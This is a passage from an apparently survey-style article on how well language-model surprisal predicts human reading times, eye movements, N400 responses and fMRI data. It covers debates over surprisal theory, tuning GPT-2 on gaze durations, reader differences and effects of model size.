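They then used the logit lens to see what each layer would predict, and counted how many of the top ten guesses were real words. In one test sentence, the ecosystem of Easter Island "was suffering from the effects of" something. The guesses from Pythia's early layers were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, while GPT-2's included "the", "a" and "in". RoBERTa's guesses started out as words, turned into fragments and punctuation in the middle layers, and then became words again.

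This shows that similar probabilities can come from different computations, but the logit lens may exaggerate the differences. Pythia uses separate matrices to embed tokens and to produce predictions, while the other two models use the same matrix for both, so the lens may work especially badly on Pythia's early layers. The experiment also compared the models with people's guesses, not with reading times. The comparison of recurrent models and transformers is better evidence that different mechanisms can fit reading data equally well.

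### A quantity or an explanation

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues use these results to criticise how researchers test surprisal theory. Hale's original model specified the grammar readers use and how they analyse a sentence with it, but a surprisal value from GPT-2 does not describe what a reader knows or does.

They object most to computing surprisal with dozens or hundreds of models and keeping the one that fits best. Such a search can find a good predictor without explaining why it works. They advise researchers to say in advance which model features they consider plausible for people, and advise reviewers not to routinely ask for surprisal from the latest model as an extra control.

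Defenders of surprisal theory regard its neutrality about mechanisms as a strength. Futrell, Gibson and Levy argued in 2020 that surprisal measures the work needed to update one's beliefs about things such as grammar, meaning or the people in a story, whatever form those beliefs take. Researchers can then test whether effort follows probability without first settling how the mind represents a sentence.

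Both sides can be right, because they have different purposes. Neutrality about mechanisms helps researchers who use GPT-2 to test a theory of reading, but not those who ask whether GPT-2 itself reads like a person.

### Training for the score

Kiegeland and colleagues trained GPT-2 directly on gaze durations. At each step, they found the regression model that best predicted reading times from surprisal, word frequency and word length. They then adjusted GPT-2 so that its surprisals would reduce the remaining error:

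objective = −(mean squared error of the best regression) − λ × (change in the model's predictions)

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The table shows how much predictive power the smallest GPT-2 gained without the penalty. ZuCo contains sentences from Wikipedia and film reviews.

| Trained on | Tested on Dundee | Tested on Provo | Tested on ZuCo |
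|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | +43% | +18% | +25% |
| Provo | +30% | +25% | +20% |
| ZuCo | +17% | +2% | +61% |

These gains are somewhat inflated because they use the model's highest test score from any point in training. Training the model on Dundee or ZuCo did not consistently improve its results on Provo.

Still, some of what the model learned carried over to other readers and texts. Training on about 1,100 words from Provo improved the predictions for Dundee by 30%. The model may have moved closer to readers' expectations. It may also have learned something simpler, such as a better way to combine word length and frequency. During training, the regression came to rely more on surprisal and less on length, possibly because surprisal had begun to account for some of the effect of length.

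The tuned models became worse at predicting text and slightly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The text they generated was also usually more repetitive. A stronger penalty reduced both the damage and the gains.

A good fit to reading data is weaker evidence if the model was trained on reading times, as Yoshida and colleagues' garden-path model was. Comparing such a model's score with that of a model trained only on text would be misleading.

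### Which reader is the standard

Two people can have different surprisals for the same word. For example, a reader who knows where Elvis was born may have little trouble with "Tupelo". Oh and Linzen describe a study by Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) of readers with expertise in subjects such as biology and physics. Training language models on some text from these fields improved their predictions for the experts, but too much of it made the predictions worse.

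Haller, Bolliger and Jäger (2024), in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, tested whether models fit some readers better than others. They had 61 native German speakers read texts and take 13 tests of memory, attention, intelligence and reading fluency. Readers with higher scores generally slowed down less on surprising words. For a word one standard deviation more surprising than average, as measured by the smallest GPT-2, a reader one standard deviation above average in fluency slowed down less than an average reader did, by about 1.9% of gaze duration. That is roughly 5 milliseconds on a 250-millisecond gaze.

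Surprisal from all five models predicted gaze durations better for the half of readers with smaller vocabularies. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models emulate readers with lower verbal intelligence.

A simpler explanation is that skilled readers may barely slow down on surprising words, which would leave less in their data for any model's surprisal to predict. The working memory results also make it hard to match the models to one type of reader. Surprisal better predicted the reading data of people with low scores on one memory test, while entropy from the same models better predicted the data of people with high scores.

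The relation between reading skill and sensitivity to surprisal differs between native and second-language readers. Haller and colleagues cite work by Berzak and Levy (2023), who found that second-language readers become more sensitive to surprisal as their proficiency grows. In native readers, greater fluency went with less sensitivity.

One person's surprisal effect is also hard to measure reliably. Haller and colleagues report that earlier work found low agreement between sessions, perhaps because people differ from day to day in how awake or motivated they are. If the effects from two sessions correlated at 0.25, no stable trait of the readers could correlate with the effects from a single session at more than √0.25 = 0.5. Combining four sessions, as Haller and colleagues did, reduces this problem. A corpus that records each reader once can support conclusions about the average reader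 much better than about individuals.

### Reading for an answer and reading again

The same person also reads differently depending on the task. In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times*, Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) used the OneStop recordings to compare ordinary reading with searching for an answer. They also looked at rereading. After ten articles, each participant reread the tenth and then one of the first nine.

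Readers slowed down on surprising words in all of these conditions, and the relation was roughly linear. But surprisal had less predictive power when people were looking for an answer, and less on a second reading than on the first.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues then gave the models the same information the readers had. For people searching for an answer, they put the question before the paragraph, which did not improve the predictions. For people rereading a paragraph, they put the whole paragraph before its second appearance. Surprisal then dropped to nearly zero for most words and lost almost all its predictive power. Larger models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

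The collapse on repeated text is strong evidence that the models' memory differs from people's. The models can copy a paragraph they have just seen, while readers remember only part of it. The main test was slightly unfair, because the models saw the two copies back to back, whereas the participants had read other paragraphs in between. But when Gruteke Klein and colleagues put the intervening paragraphs into the context of one small model, the result was similar.

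The result for questions is less clearly a failure of the models. The journalists wrote the articles without knowing the questions, so readers often learn more from a question about which words matter than about which words come next. Gruteke Klein and colleagues point out that someone may skim a passage because it is irrelevant rather than easy. Even perfect word probabilities wouldn't predict such skimming, so this result challenges the idea that surprisal alone determines how language affects reading times.

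### Comparing eyes, button presses and brains

A model that processes text the way people do should also predict other measures of human language processing well. Michaelov and colleagues compared their 14 models on six sets of reading times and six sets of N400 responses. The table also includes two brain-scan datasets from a separate study.

| Measure | Material | Fit of larger models |
|---|---|---|
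| Go-past time | Dundee and Provo | worse on both |
| Self-paced reading | Natural Stories | worse |
| Self-paced reading | Smith and Levy's passages | no clear trend |
| Self-paced reading | sentences built to vary in predictability | better |
| Maze task | Natural Stories | worse |
| N400 | six sets of sentences built for experiments | better on four |
| fMRI | stories and short passages | worse on both |

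Eye movements and the N400 appear to rank the models in opposite orders. However, all the N400 experiments used sentences that researchers had written to be more or less predictable, as did the one self-paced reading study in which larger models did better. Michaelov and colleagues therefore suspect that the type of text matters more than the type of measurement. Recording both the N400 and eye movements on the same texts would help separate the effect of the text from that of the measurement.

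The best model design also depends on the measure. A recurrent model fit each of the six N400 datasets best, while transformers did best on both eye-tracking corpora. According to *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, Merkx and Frank found a different pattern in 2020, with transformers having an advantage in self-paced reading but not in eye tracking. A model that ranks first on one measure is therefore not necessarily the most human-like in general.

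The Maze task is useful for very surprising words. Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021) note in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* that Maze times keep rising linearly with surprisal even above 20 bits, while self-paced reading times may level off. Levelling off would hide differences between models on those words. But the Maze task is an unusual way to read, and it prevents people from skipping words or looking back.

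fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain, is much slower. For *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler used one dataset with a scan every two seconds, long enough for several spoken words. In it, 78 people listened to the Natural Stories texts. In the other, 14 people read short passages, with one brain response per sentence.

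Lin and Schuler (2025) tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families and found that surprisal from the larger models predicted both datasets worse. An earlier study with fewer models had found no trend.

The evidence from the short passages is weak, because Lin and Schuler used only the surprisal of each sentence's last word, and the trend was no longer significant when they averaged over participants. They also left word frequency out of the baseline. This may favour smaller models, because their surprisals stay closer to word frequency.

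Other fMRI studies found that larger models match brain activity better, but they used the models' internal vectors instead of surprisal. Which measure researchers take from a model can therefore matter as much as whether they compare it with eye movements or brain activity.

### The case for the benchmark

Reading data give more detailed results than most tests of language models. An eye-tracking corpus has several measurements for nearly every word a person looked at, while a question-answering test gives one result per question. Researchers can therefore see where a model goes wrong as well as how often. Oh and Schuler used this detail to trace much of the larger models' misfit to names and other rare words.

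Fluent output doesn't raise a model's score. Participants read fixed texts written by other people, and the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the words in those texts. A chatbot may sound convincingly human and still give a word such as "Tupelo" a far higher probability than most readers would. Training on reading times can raise the score, but researchers can check for this by testing the model on new readers and texts.

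A model's failures to match reading data are often more informative than its successes. Many kinds of model can fit data from ordinary text about equally well, but if a model predicts a repeated paragraph almost perfectly, its memory of the text clearly differs from a person's. Mismatches on garden-path sentences similarly suggest that readers go through a process of repair that surprisal doesn't capture.

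Oh and Linzen propose experiments to test their explanation that models remember too much. Participants could read sentences containing facts and then say which facts they already knew. If the models' knowledge of facts is the cause, they should underestimate reading times mainly for people who didn't know the fact. Other texts could require readers to remember a list or a character's name across passages of varying length.

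They also recommend building models with more human-like memories, including a return to recurrent networks. The evidence for this is mixed. Several studies improved the fit to reading data by weakening a model's access to earlier words, but Oh and Linzen also cite one by Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in which a fleeting memory helped transformers learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times. In Michaelov and colleagues' comparison, larger recurrent models fit most of the reading data worse, just as larger transformers did. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to the whole approach because adjusting a model until it matches people doesn't explain why people read as they do.

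Wilcox makes the more modest proposal of using language models only as statistical estimators, a position between treating them as theories of the mind and dismissing them as irrelevant to linguistics. Such an estimator doesn't have to be large, and Wilcox considers about 120 million parameters and two billion training tokens enough.

Pythia models fit English reading times best after two billion tokens of training. If researchers choose a model to estimate surprisal because it fits reading times, its good fit to the same data is no longer independent support for surprisal theory. They can avoid this by choosing the model on one corpus and testing the theory on another, or by repeating the test with many models, as Gruteke Klein and colleagues did with 30.
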